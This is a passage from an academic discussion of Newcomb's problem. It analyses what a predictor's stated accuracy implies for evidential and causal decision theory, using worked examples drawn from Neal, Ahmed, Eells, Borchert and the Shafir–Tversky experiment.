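Besides Neal's reasons, which are simplicity and a focus on the predictor's skill, there is an argument from arithmetic. The formula for overall accuracy, a = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r2, can be rearranged as

a = r2 + q × (r1 − r2)

If r1 and r2 differ, overall accuracy varies with the base rate q, the share of people who take one box. A predictor with r1 = 0.95 and r2 = 0.7 is right 90% of the time when 80% of people take one box, and 75% of the time when only 20% do, although r1 and r2 are the same in both cases. The extreme case is a predictor that always forecasts two boxes. It has r1 = 0 and r2 = 1, so r1 − r2 is −1 and its accuracy is 1 − q, the share of two-boxers.

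The term containing q disappears if and only if r1 = r2, so overall accuracy is the same for every base rate only when the two accuracies are equal. If someone calls a predictor "90% accurate" and means this to hold for any proportion of one-boxers, she is therefore committed to r1 = r2 = 0.9. This seems a good reason to read "90% accurate" that way in a thought experiment that doesn't mention a group of choosers. It is a much weaker reason when the 90% comes from a track record, because a track record always comes from a particular group.

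The argument also doesn't show that a Newcomb problem needs equal accuracies. Lewis's average, (r1 + r2)/2, doesn't depend on the base rate either, and it determines J whether or not the accuracies are equal. For the predictor with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.7, the average is 0.825, which gives J = 0.65. An author who wanted one number to determine the evidential verdict could state this average without saying how the errors divide between the two choices, but readers would probably mistake it for overall accuracy.

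### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Equal accuracies are easy to stipulate, but it is less obvious that any real procedure would produce them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed called Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor "a science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees and describes a predictor that could work with present-day technology, though its accuracy is below 90% in his main example.

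It relies on the fact that groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything. Philosophy graduate students presumably differ from the general population in how much they like popcorn, and also in how often they would take one box. Broad groups contain plenty of people who would take one box and plenty who would take both, so Neal combines attributes to get narrower groups. One of his categories is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 such categories. An attribute can be useful without influencing the choice. Height probably doesn't influence it, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men.

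Three numbers describe each category i:

- wᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to it.
- qᵢ is its one-boxing rate, the share of its members who would take one box.
- pᵢ is the probability with which the predictor forecasts "one box" for a member.

The predictor has to estimate the first two (Neal has it stage fake Newcomb problems for the purpose), but it is free to choose the third. Within a category the forecast is a random draw that has nothing to do with the individual. So the members of category i who take one box and receive a one-box forecast make up a fraction wᵢqᵢpᵢ of the whole population. Adding these fractions over all categories and dividing by the share of one-boxers gives the accuracy for one-boxers, and the same steps for two-boxers give the other accuracy:

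r1 = Σ wᵢqᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢqᵢ

r2 = Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The denominators are the base rate q and 1 − q. The predictor has to choose its pᵢ so that the two lines are equal, as condition (i) requires.

Neal's main example has two categories, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and one-boxing rates of 0.05 and 0.55. Among 1,000 people this means:

| Category | Members | Take one box | Take both boxes |
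|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Second | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The obvious procedure is to forecast whatever most members of the person's category do, which is two boxes for everyone in the first category (p1 = 0) and one box for everyone in the second (p2 = 1). This gets 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers right, so the accuracy rates are good but unequal, with r1 = 0.733 and r2 = 0.894.

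To equalise them the predictor has to catch more one-boxers. The 40 it misses are all in the first category, where it can't tell them from the 760 two-boxers, so all it can do is forecast one-boxing for some members at random. With p2 still at 1, the two accuracies are equal when

(40 × p1 + 110) / 150 = 760 × (1 − p1) / 850

The solution is p1 = 0.139. The predictor now forecasts one-boxing for about 111 of the 800 people in the first category. About 6 of them are one-boxers it used to miss, and the other 105 are two-boxers it used to get right. Both accuracies come to 0.770, the highest common value possible with these categories. The predictor can also make them equal at a lower value by randomising more. For example, p1 = 0.366 and p2 = 0.685 make both accuracies 0.6.

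### What equal accuracy costs

The equalised predictor is correct less often than one that always forecasts two boxes, which would be right 85% of the time because 85% of these people take both boxes.

| Forecasting rule | r1 | r2 | a | J | Evidential margin for one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two boxes" for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| The category's majority choice | 0.733 | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.627 | $626,000 |
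| Equalised | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.541 | $540,000 |

By overall accuracy the equalised predictor is the worst of the three, yet its J is 0.54, and an evidential decision theorist who faces it takes one box by more than half a million dollars. Equalising did make the predictor worse at telling the two kinds of people apart, though. Replacing r1 and r2 in J = r1 + r2 − 1 with the sums above and collecting terms gives

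J = Σ wᵢpᵢ(qᵢ − q) / (q(1 − q))

A one-box forecast therefore raises J in a category where one-boxing is more common than in the whole population, and lowers it where one-boxing is less common. In the example, the formula reduces to J = 0.627 × (p2 − p1). The majority rule already has the largest possible gap between p2 and p1, so any randomising in the first category reduces J. The rule that gives people the strongest evidential reason to take one box therefore leaves the accuracies unequal.

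The comparison in that formula is with the base rate, not one half, which explains another of Neal's examples. A tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody in the remaining nine tenths does. Most people in each category take both boxes, so a predictor that forecasts each category's majority choice forecasts two-boxing for everyone. Its accuracy is 96% and its J is zero. Neal's predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for 94.1% of the smaller category and for nobody else. It is right about 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers, so its J is 0.88. It distinguishes one-boxers from two-boxers far better than the first predictor, although its overall accuracy is about two percentage points lower.

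An auditor who checked only the one-box forecasts would think poorly of this predictor, because 60% of those forecasts are wrong. But based on the population figures alone, someone who takes one box has a 94.1% chance of finding the million.

Predictors with identical values of r1 and r2 can also treat particular kinds of people very differently. In Neal's example with three categories, the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the one-boxing rates are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The highest accuracy a predictor can reach equally for both choices is 0.707. An accuracy of 0.6 for both is possible with any value of p1 from 0 to 1, provided the predictor adjusts the other two probabilities to match. At p1 = 0 it forecasts two boxes for everyone in the first category, although 80% of them take only one, while at p1 = 1 it forecasts one box for all of them. J is 0.2 in both cases, and evidential decision theory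 recommends the same choice to someone who doesn't know which category she is in.

### Equal accuracies in a different crowd

Neal's predictor also shows a limit to the argument from arithmetic, which held r1 and r2 fixed while the base rate changed. Suppose the equalised predictor, with p1 = 0.139 and p2 = 1, is applied to a population in which the two categories are equally large. The one-boxing rates within the categories and the way the predictor makes its forecasts stay the same.

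| Population | q | r1 | r2 | a | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of 80% and 20% | 0.15 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.541 |
| Categories of 50% and 50% | 0.30 | 0.928 | 0.585 | 0.688 | 0.513 |

The accuracies are no longer equal because only 8% of one-boxers in the new population come from the first category, where the predictor usually gets one-boxers wrong, compared with 27% in the original population. To make the accuracies equal again, the predictor would have to stop randomising in the first category and start randomising in the second (p1 = 0, p2 = 0.808). The best common accuracy it could then reach is 0.740.

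If twice as many one-boxers turn up but the mix of people among them is the same, r1 doesn't change. The same holds for two-boxers and r2. So when the two accuracies are equal, the accuracy figure doesn't depend on how many one-boxers there are, but it still depends on what they are like. For a predictor of this kind, "77% accurate for each choice" still describes the predictor together with a population.

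Neal could accept this without giving up condition (i), because he assumes that the participants come from a fixed population, and the two rates are well defined within it. The evidential verdict also depends much less on the population than the equality does, since J barely changed between the two crowds. But a predictor of this sort has to be tuned to make the two rates equal, so equality isn't a mark of pure skill, even though the arithmetic might suggest that it is.

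### An experiment that stated two rates

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky put a Newcomb problem to 40 people in research they published in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). As Neal recounts it, the participants had first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, two-player games in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They then read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their preference in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. They also read that the program had been remarkably successful, and that 92% of participants who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who chose both.

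There was no such program. The announcement nevertheless described an imperfect predictor better than most philosophical papers do, because it told participants how often people who made each choice had found the points. In the terms used here r1 is 0.92, r2 is 0.83 and J is 0.75, and

evidential value of one box = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

evidential value of both boxes = 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

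Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both. Neal counts the unequal accuracy rates as one way this falls short of a proper Newcomb problem, but calls the discrepancy minor because both accuracies were reasonably high. It isn't a defect for the evidential verdict, because with these prizes J only has to exceed 20/250 = 0.08, and it is many times larger. His more serious complaints are that the stakes were around a dollar and that the participants spent little time on the question.

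Shafir and Tversky saw the one-boxing as a failure to reason through the consequences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma questions, some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, though they would not have cooperated had they known it, whichever it was. Perhaps some one-boxers likewise would have taken both boxes had they known what was in Box B. But one box had the higher evidential value by 167.5 points, so a participant who followed evidential decision theory would also have taken one box, and the 65% rate of one-boxing fits both explanations. Announcing rates of 52% and 48% would have helped to separate them, because J would then be 0.04, two boxes would have the higher evidential value by 140 points to 130, and evidential decision theory could not explain why anyone still took one box.

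How Shafir and Tversky filled Box B is unclear. Neal guesses that they always put the 250 points in, to avoid controversy. In that case, participants faced a constant predictor that was right 65% of the time, and those who took both boxes got 20 more points than those who took one.

The earlier answers did contain some information about the final choice. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These rates are nearly equal without any deliberate randomising, and J is 0.41. At the prizes offered, one-boxing against such a predictor has an evidential value of 175 points and two-boxing 92.5. Overall, the rule would have been right about 70% of the time, only five percentage points more often than always predicting one box.

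Neal warns that 70% and 71% are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and scored it on the same 40 people. The sample is also small. Only 14 people took both boxes, so each of them accounts for seven percentage points of r2. Even if the rule had been fixed in advance, the standard error of J would be about 0.15. Neal still finds it plausible that a predictor built on answers like these could reach an equal accuracy well above one half, and the data are at least consistent with that.

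## The view that the figure applies to you unless you know better

One way to complete an accuracy figure is to apply it to yourself by default. If you know of no relevant difference between yourself and the people in the predictor's record, your probability that the predictor is right about you is 90%.

Arif Ahmed wrote this view into the problem itself in his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In a sentence that Neal quotes, Ahmed says that anyone who faces the boxes has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now from" all the others who ever face them. The book defends evidential decision theory, according to Weirich's (2015) review of the same title. An evidential decision theorist who wants to calculate with a track record needs some stipulation of this kind.

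In *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, a discussion on Less Wrong, one participant complained that a predictor who is right with probability 0.9 leaves the problem underspecified, because the correct decision depends on where the errors come from. Another commenter offered much the same view as a "natural correction", which was to specify that you know only the figure of 90%, that you know of no correlation between the predictor's successes and the characteristics of the people it predicts, and that those people did not differ from you in any way you consider relevant. The critic objected that without facts about the errors, the figure adds nothing to the statement that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. The commenter replied that the purpose of probabilities is to put numbers on possibilities you can't rule out.

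The default has to turn a frequency among other people into your probability that the predictor is right about you. It also has to give that probability the same value whichever choice you make. The correction covers this second requirement, because a person's choice is one of the characteristics that might have been correlated with the predictor's successes.

### From overall accuracy to your own probabilities

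Knowing of no correlation is weaker than knowing that there is none, and the predictor's actual accuracies, r1 and r2, could be far apart. The default can still give the right answer if you have no idea which choice is more common. Take a predictor with q = 0.8, r1 = 0.95 and r2 = 0.7, and its mirror image with q = 0.2, r1 = 0.7 and r2 = 0.95. Both are 90% accurate overall. Suppose you think it equally likely that you face either of them, and you regard yourself as a typical member of the population, whichever it is. Then

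P(you take one box) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

P(you take one box and the predictor is right) = ½ × 0.8 × 0.95 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.45

Dividing the second line by the first gives a probability of 0.9 that the predictor is right, given that you take one box. The same steps give 0.9 for taking both. The result equals the overall accuracy whatever the particular numbers, because the first line is always one half and the second is always half the overall accuracy, q·r1 + (1 − q)·r2.

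The result holds even for constant predictors. In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts that everyone will make whichever choice most people make. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 0.9 or 0.1, and you think the two are equally likely. If you take one box, the odds are nine to one that you belong to a population of mostly one-boxers, where every opaque box is full. If you take both, the odds are nine to one that every opaque box is empty. Your choice is therefore as good a sign of what is in the box as it would be with a predictor who had examined you and was 90% accurate for each choice. Neal thinks you should take both boxes in this game, but an evidential decision theorist takes one and values that choice $799,000 more highly.

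The symmetry between the two choices doesn't have to be exact. Someone who starts out 99% sure that most people take both boxes would give a full box a probability of 0.083 if she took one box and 0.001 if she took both. Her expected payoff would still be about $81,000 higher if she took one box.

### How much doubt the default tolerates

Once you know the base rate, your choice no longer tells you anything about what a constant predictor forecasts. Suppose you know that 10% of people take one box and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. You have a credence (a degree of belief) of c that it is equally accurate for both choices, with r1 = r2 = 0.9. Otherwise, you think, it always forecasts two boxes. The base rate is the same in both cases, so your choice doesn't change c, and

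P(full box, given that you take one) = 0.9 × c

P(full box, given that you take both) = 0.1 × c

The difference is 0.8 × c, so one-boxing leads by

0.8 × c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive when c is above 0.00125, or one chance in 800. Someone who follows evidential decision theory and is 99% sure that the predictor is constant therefore still takes one box, because its expected value is $7,000 higher than that of taking both. If the large prize is $10,000 instead, c has to exceed 0.125, or one chance in eight, so the same person takes both boxes.

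At the usual payoffs, an evidential decision theorist has little need to argue that the default is the only reasonable reading of "90% accurate". She can think it is probably wrong and still make the choice that follows from it. The argument matters more when the prizes are closer in value, because doubts that a sensible person might have can then change which choice she should make.

### Which group's record applies to you

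Doubt about the predictor is different from doubt about whether you resemble the people in its record. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a predictor can do well in one and badly in another, so you have to choose which group's frequency to adopt. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

A predictor that is always right about 80% of people and tosses a coin for the rest is right 80% + 10% = 90% of the time. If the two groups contain the same share of one-boxers, it is also 90% accurate for each choice. But its accuracy is 100% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one, so 0.9 doesn't describe how well it predicts people like any particular individual. Under evidential decision theory, someone who knows she is in the larger group should take one box, by a margin of $999,000. Someone who knows she is in the smaller group should take both, because the coin toss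 doesn't depend on her choice. The figure of 0.9 is correct only for someone who can't tell which group she is in and thinks it 80% likely to be the larger one.

If you are unsure which group you are in and your credence that it is the larger one is g, your probability that the predictor is right is g + (1 − g)/2 for either choice, so J equals g. Under evidential decision theory, you should then take both boxes only if you are more than 99.9% sure that the predictor tossed a coin for you. With the $10,000 prize, the threshold is 90%.

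How far a group can depart from the overall record depends on its size. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population and the predictor's overall accuracy is a. Even if every mistake falls within that group, its accuracy there is at least

1 − (1 − a)/s

With a = 0.9, the predictor could be doing no better than a coin toss for up to a fifth of the population, or it could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up a tenth. With a = 0.9999, a group for which it did no better than a coin toss could contain at most one person in 5,000. Neal makes the same point informally, saying that the higher the accuracy, the harder it is to believe that you are in the small minority the predictor gets wrong.

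In the Less Wrong discussion, the critic had said that an agent should take both boxes if the predictor relies on psychological tests from the agent's childhood. The commenter who proposed the correction answered that if people consistently beat the predictor with this reasoning, its accuracy couldn't be 90%. The critic asked why not, if only 10% of people reasoned that way. The critic's arithmetic is right, since a predictor can be wrong about all of them and still be 90% accurate. But the reply helps only someone who has reason to think she is in that 10%, and having thought of the argument is weak evidence of that when many others may have thought of it too.

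### What you know about yourself

Neal turns the default into an explicit requirement, which he calls condition (k). His condition (i), equal accuracy, is about observed frequencies, while condition (k) is about you. Let B stand for everything you know that could bear on how predictable you are, and let R be the predictor's accuracy. The condition is

P(correct, given that you take one box and B) = P(correct, given that you take both and B) = R

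B includes private facts, such as that you hated your decision theory course, that you have a headache, or that you felt drawn to one box a minute ago. Neal compares the two conditions to a distinction the philosopher Ellery Eells drew in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person deciding, and only the second kind matters for the decision.

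Neal tests the condition on his category predictor. The condition fails completely if you know your own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for its members. In his main example, someone in the larger category who knows that this rate is 13.9% should give her box a 13.9% chance of being full, whether she takes one box or two. If the predictor published these rates and everyone knew their category, no one's choice would be evidence about her own box. But one-boxers as a group would still find the million 77% of the time and two-boxers 23% of the time, assuming that publication didn't change what they chose.

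The condition holds exactly when you don't know your category, even if you know everything else about how the predictor works. It is hard to imagine not knowing your category if it is based on age or height, but easy if it is based on brain volume or gene variants.

The cases in between take more work. Suppose you know your category and how large each category is, but have no idea how many people in each take one box. Neal's procedure for a Bayesian chooser has four steps:

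1. Treat every combination of one-boxing rates as equally likely.
2. Discard the combinations with which the predictor couldn't have reached its stated accuracy.
3. Reweight the rest by how likely they make your own choice, since taking one box suggests that one-boxing is common in your category.
4. Work out how often the predictor would forecast one box for your category under each combination, and take the weighted average.

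Neal proves that if the categories are equally large and your initial beliefs treat them alike, knowing your category doesn't help you, and your probability that the predictor is right is exactly R. The same is true if the sizes are unknown and you have no more reason to think one category large than another. It also holds for private traits that the predictor knows nothing about, provided that your beliefs don't single out any trait or category. Neal also proves that if your beliefs about each category treat one-boxing and two-boxing alike, you should think the predictor equally likely to be right whichever you choose, though that probability may differ from R.

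He also calculates what happens when the symmetry fails. In each case below, the predictor is 70% accurate for each choice and there are two categories. The last three columns apply the evidential formula to his probabilities, first with the usual large prize of $1,000,000 and then with one of $10,000.

| What the chooser knows | P(correct), one box | P(correct), both | J | Margin for one box | Margin, $10,000 prize |
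|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not her category | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 | $399,000 | $3,000 |
| She is in the category with 80% of people | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.434 | $433,000 | $3,340 |
| She is in the category with 20% | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.262 | $261,000 | $1,620 |
| She has a private trait that 80% share | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.469 | $468,000 | $3,690 |
| She has a private trait that 20% share | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.124 | $123,000 | $240 |
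| Neal's extreme case | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 | $55,000 | −$440 |

The predictor is right about 70% of people overall, so the second and third rows must average to 0.7 when weighted by category size (0.8 × 0.717 + 0.2 × 0.631). A small category contributes little to the predictor's overall record, so that record is weaker evidence about its members. A rare private trait has the same effect, and in this example the effect is stronger.

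In the extreme case, the chooser belongs to the smaller category and starts with definite expectations, different for each category, about how people choose. If she takes both boxes, she should think the predictor is only 28.7% likely to be right, less than half the advertised figure. Neal counts this as a clear violation of condition (k).

But the violation doesn't change the evidential verdict at the usual payoffs. Her chance of a full box is 76.9% if she takes one box and 71.3% if she takes both, and that gap of under six percentage points is worth far more than $1,000. Condition (k) guarantees that you can put R into the formula, but evidential and causal decision theory can disagree without it. Their disagreement only requires J to exceed 0.001 given everything you know. Most of Neal's departures from R are too small to matter by that standard. With the $10,000 prize, though, the verdict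 reverses in the extreme case and nearly reverses in the case of the rare private trait.

These results concern simplified people who know only one or two relevant facts about themselves. Real choosers know much more, and Neal admits that their private knowledge is the biggest threat to his condition. You might think of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes and conclude that a predictor who knew only your category couldn't have anticipated it. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits people think unusual are common within them. He says that whether this would work with real people is an empirical question, and he needs only that such a case be easy to imagine.

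### The philosophy student on the game show

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, illustrate the case for one box with a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single working parent, takes one box because most people who do so win the million, and she wins it. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant for giving up $1,000. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew about her studies, the student says that Cassandra asked about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and says it was a good thing she took both, since she goes home with $1,000.

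Neal thinks the student was right. She knows that Cassandra asked one question, and she can tell from her classmates that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that her box is empty. Cassandra's 99% record is real but irrelevant to the student, who might as well be looking into a transparent box. Most advocates of either theory agree that you should take both boxes when you can see what is in them.

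He then tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just started the course after a career in military intelligence, and that her classmates keep quiet. In this version, she doesn't know what philosophy students usually do, so if she considers herself typical of them, her own inclination is some evidence of what Cassandra forecast. But she may well think that her background makes her atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without having any skill at predicting the few with that background. This is the reference-class problem again, and it can't be settled from Cassandra's record alone.

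Viger and his co-authors' account of the predictor offers a possible answer. They assume that her success is no accident, and agree that you should take both boxes if she has merely been lucky. They infer that there must be signs of what a player will eventually do, and that the predictor is sensitive to these signs even if the player is unaware of them and changes her mind several times. On that assumption, Cassandra may have learned more from the interview than the answer to her question, for example from the student's tone or hesitation.

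This possibility need not be likely. Suppose the student has a credence of d that Cassandra noticed something that revealed the student's final choice, and is otherwise certain that the box is empty. Taking one box then has an evidential value of d × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better if d exceeds 0.001. So Neal's criticism succeeds if the student can be practically certain that her one answer determined the forecast, which is how he reads the story, but it fails for an evidential decision theorist who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that an oracle with a 99% record noticed something else.

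### Knowing your own inclinations

What people know about their own minds poses a more general challenge to the default. The standard illustration descends from Nozick's gene example. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both, and she would rather smoke whether or not she has the lesion. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke, but evidential decision theory seems to forbid it, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The theory's defenders reply that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. Once Susan notices this desire, she already has evidence of the lesion, and her choice gives her no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge. The desire "screens off" the lesion from the act, meaning that the two are no longer correlated among people known to have the same desire.

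The same reasoning applies to a predictor who reads inclinations. Suppose 1,000 people face such a predictor, half of them initially inclined towards each choice, and 90% of each half act on their first inclination. The predictor detects each person's inclination perfectly and forecasts that they will follow it. It is then right about 450 of the 500 people who take one box and 450 of the 500 who take both, so r1 = r2 = 0.9. But if you know that you were first inclined to take one box, you know that your box is full, and it stays full if you switch. J is zero for you, so under evidential decision theory you should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

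Ahmed thinks something like this may have happened in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. If the participants believed the program had identified the causes of their initial inclinations, then taking both boxes was rational under evidential decision theory too, and they weren't facing a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think the participants had that belief.

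Eells argued for a stronger conclusion in 1982. A rational agent's beliefs and desires determine which act she judges correct. A common cause can influence her choice only through those beliefs and desires, because rationality fixes which decision rule she uses. If she knows her own beliefs and desires, she can't learn anything more about the common cause from her choice. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever in her past shaped both her choice and the forecast. So a rational, self-aware chooser would get no evidence about the box from her choice, and the 90% figure would not apply to her.

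Neal replies that this requires everyone involved to be rational in a very demanding sense. They must have worked out which decision theory is correct, as well as trying to be rational. More than fifty years of argument over Newcomb's problem suggest that many careful people are wrong about decision theory and stay wrong for decades. The players all want more money and have the same beliefs about the set-up, so one-boxers and two-boxers may well differ in the rule they follow. If the predictor detects that rule, then knowing your beliefs and desires doesn't screen off the forecast from your choice.

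Ahmed considers it absurd that a lesion could cause smoking through a decision rule, since the lesion would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation with cancer. Neal answers with a story in which everybody has heard of the correlation and everybody wants to smoke, so only a difference in decision rules could explain why some people don't. His story is contrived, as he admits, but the corresponding assumption is part of Newcomb's problem, where all the players know the rules.

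Eells's argument could be made again about the player's decision rule. A player who knows which rule she follows, and knows that the predictor looked only at that, can infer the forecast before she acts. But she needs to know her rule and what it will recommend before she has finished deliberating, and many people who face Newcomb's problem don't know either.

Self-knowledge also has to be nearly complete before it changes what evidential decision theory recommends at the usual payoffs. Suppose that, among people first inclined to take one box, the opaque box is full for 95% of those who go on to take one and for 90% of those who switch to both. Knowing your inclination then removes most of the predictor's apparent skill, but J is still 0.05, and the evidential expected value of taking one box is still $49,000 higher than that of taking both.

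### Evidence too thin for a number

The default assumes that your evidence supports a definite probability. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that it sometimes doesn't, and that a precise credence is then irrational. He borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon. A box holds many coloured balls, some with red spots, and you know only that exactly three are blue and that one of those three has a red spot. If you draw a ball, your credence that it has a red spot, given that it is blue, should be one third. But you have no basis for any particular unconditional credence that it has a red spot.

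Borchert thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A detailed record of 10,000 cases can support precise credences that the box is full given each choice, but it doesn't follow that you should have a precise unconditional credence that your box is full. You could calculate one from your probability of taking one box, but Borchert objects to basing a choice on a forecast of that choice.

Evidential decision theory can still calculate a recommendation, because it needs only the conditional credences. Causal decision theory needs the unconditional credence, so strictly speaking its formula gives no recommendation. Borchert doesn't regard this as a serious problem for two-boxers. They can add a dominance principle to their theory, because two-boxing has the higher causal value whatever the unconditional credence is.

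His argument supports the default when the record is broken down by choice. It is less friendly if all you have is one overall figure, because then the conditional credences lack a basis too. With 10% one-boxers and an overall accuracy of 90%, as before, you could be facing anything from a constant predictor to one with r1 = 1 and r2 = 0.889. Someone who refuses to weight these possibilities needs a rule for choosing without precise probabilities, and the rules that Borchert discusses in defending causal decision theory against another puzzle disagree when applied to the evidential values here:

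- **Γ-maximin** picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest. One-boxing could be worth as little as $0 and two-boxing no less than $1,000, so it recommends both boxes.
- **Minimax regret** picks the act that could fall least far short of the alternative. One-boxing could fall short by $1,000 and two-boxing by about $888,000, so it recommends one box.
- **E-admissibility** permits any act that is best under at least one of the possibilities, so it permits either.

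A defender of the default could reply that hardly anyone's evidence is this thin. The agent doesn't need a precise value for c, the credence that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. If the only alternative is a constant predictor and she can say only that c lies between 0.01 and 0.9, one-boxing has the higher evidential value throughout that range, and all three rules recommend it. The rules disagree only if she can't rule out values below 0.00125. With the $10,000 prize, however, the threshold is 0.125, which falls within her range, so her choice again depends on which rule she adopts.

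## The view that the source of the errors must be stated

If a predictor's accuracy is below 1, we know that it makes mistakes but not why. The critic in the Less Wrong discussion, who had called a 90% accurate predictor underspecified, thought that the reason must be stated. In the critic's view, Newcomb's problem is well defined if the predictor never errs, but if it sometimes errs, the right choice depends on how and why.

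The critic gave two examples of predictors that could each be 90% accurate. If the predictor relies on psychological tests you took in childhood, the critic said, you should take both boxes. If it simulates you perfectly and then adds random noise to the result, you should take one, because you might be the simulated copy, whose choice helps determine what goes into the box.

The answers to other probability puzzles do depend on details of this kind. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* compares two versions of the well-known Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host knows where the car is and avoids it, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In a variant by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal, the host slips on a banana peel and opens the door by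 accident. The player sees the same goat behind the same door, but switching wins only half the time.

In the Monty Hall problem, the host's reason for opening a door matters because it changes how likely the player was to see what she saw. A host who knows the car's location is twice as likely to open that door if the car is behind the remaining door as if it is behind the player's own. A host who opens a door by accident is equally likely to open that one in both cases. The source of a predictor's errors can likewise change how likely a full box is, given your choice and whatever else you know.

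### Childhood tests and a noisy simulation

Suppose childhood tests gave 500 of 1,000 people a "one-box profile" and the other 500 a "two-box profile", and 90% of each group grow up to choose as their profile suggests. One of the critic's two predictors forecasts whatever each person's profile suggests. The other simulates each adult perfectly and then reverses a random tenth of its forecasts.

| Profile and choice | People | Full boxes (childhood tests) | Full boxes (noisy simulation) |
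|---|---|---|---|
| One-box profile, takes one box | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| One-box profile, takes both | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Two-box profile, takes one box | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Two-box profile, takes both | 450 | 0 | 45 |
| **Everyone who takes one box** | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| **Everyone who takes both** | 500 | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows are the same for both predictors, so r1 = r2 = 0.9 and J = 0.8. The predictors differ only when the record is split by profile. Someone who knows that she had the one-box profile, and that the predictor relied on it, knows that her box is full, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. With the noisy simulation, people who had her profile find a full box 90% of the time if they take one box and 10% if they take both, so the same theory recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff $799,000 higher.

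For an evidential decision theorist, then, the critic is right about childhood tests only if she knows how hers came out. If she doesn't, her choice is evidence of what she was like as a child and therefore of what is in the box, and one-boxing leads by the same $799,000. (A causal decision theorist takes both boxes from either predictor, provided she is sure she isn't the simulated copy.)

A vague memory of the tests is not enough to give two-boxing the higher evidential value. If she starts out 99% sure that she had the one-box profile, her probability of a full box is 99.9% if she takes one box and 91.7% if she takes both. The evidential value of one-boxing is then still about $81,000 higher. Two-boxing has the higher value only if her initial probability of having had the other profile is below about 1 in 9,000.

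### What independent noise means

The critic's "random noise" can be made exact. Let C be the person's choice, F the forecast, and E an error event with probability 1 − p. The forecast follows a simple rule:

F = C if E does not happen

F = the opposite of C if E happens

The noise is independent if E is independent of the choice, the person and everything the person knows, all taken together. Now let G be any group of people, or any information a person might have, that leaves both choices possible. Then

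P(F = C, given C = one box and G) = P(no E, given C = one box and G) = p

P(F = C, given C = both boxes and G) = P(no E, given C = both boxes and G) = p

Within G, therefore, r1 = r2 = p and J = 2p − 1, whatever share of the group takes one box.

The words "all taken together" rule out the childhood tests. That predictor errs whenever someone departs from her profile. 10% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers have done so, as have 10% of the people with each profile, so its errors are independent of choice and of profile, taken separately. An auditor who sorted the record by choice alone or by profile alone would find 90% accuracy in every group. She would have to sort by both at once to discover that the predictor was wrong about all 50 people who had a one-box profile and took both boxes.

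Independent noise is a much stronger assumption than equal accuracies. The accuracies of Neal's equalised predictor stopped being equal when it faced a different mix of people, which could not happen with independent noise. Independent noise also avoids the reference-class problem, because the predictor has the same accuracy in every group you might belong to. Neal's condition (k), that your private knowledge leaves the accuracy unchanged for either choice, holds automatically. A philosophy student may know that nearly all her classmates take both boxes and that she once hated her decision theory course, but the predictor's accuracy for her is still p. Only information about the error itself, such as a glimpse into the box, would change that accuracy.

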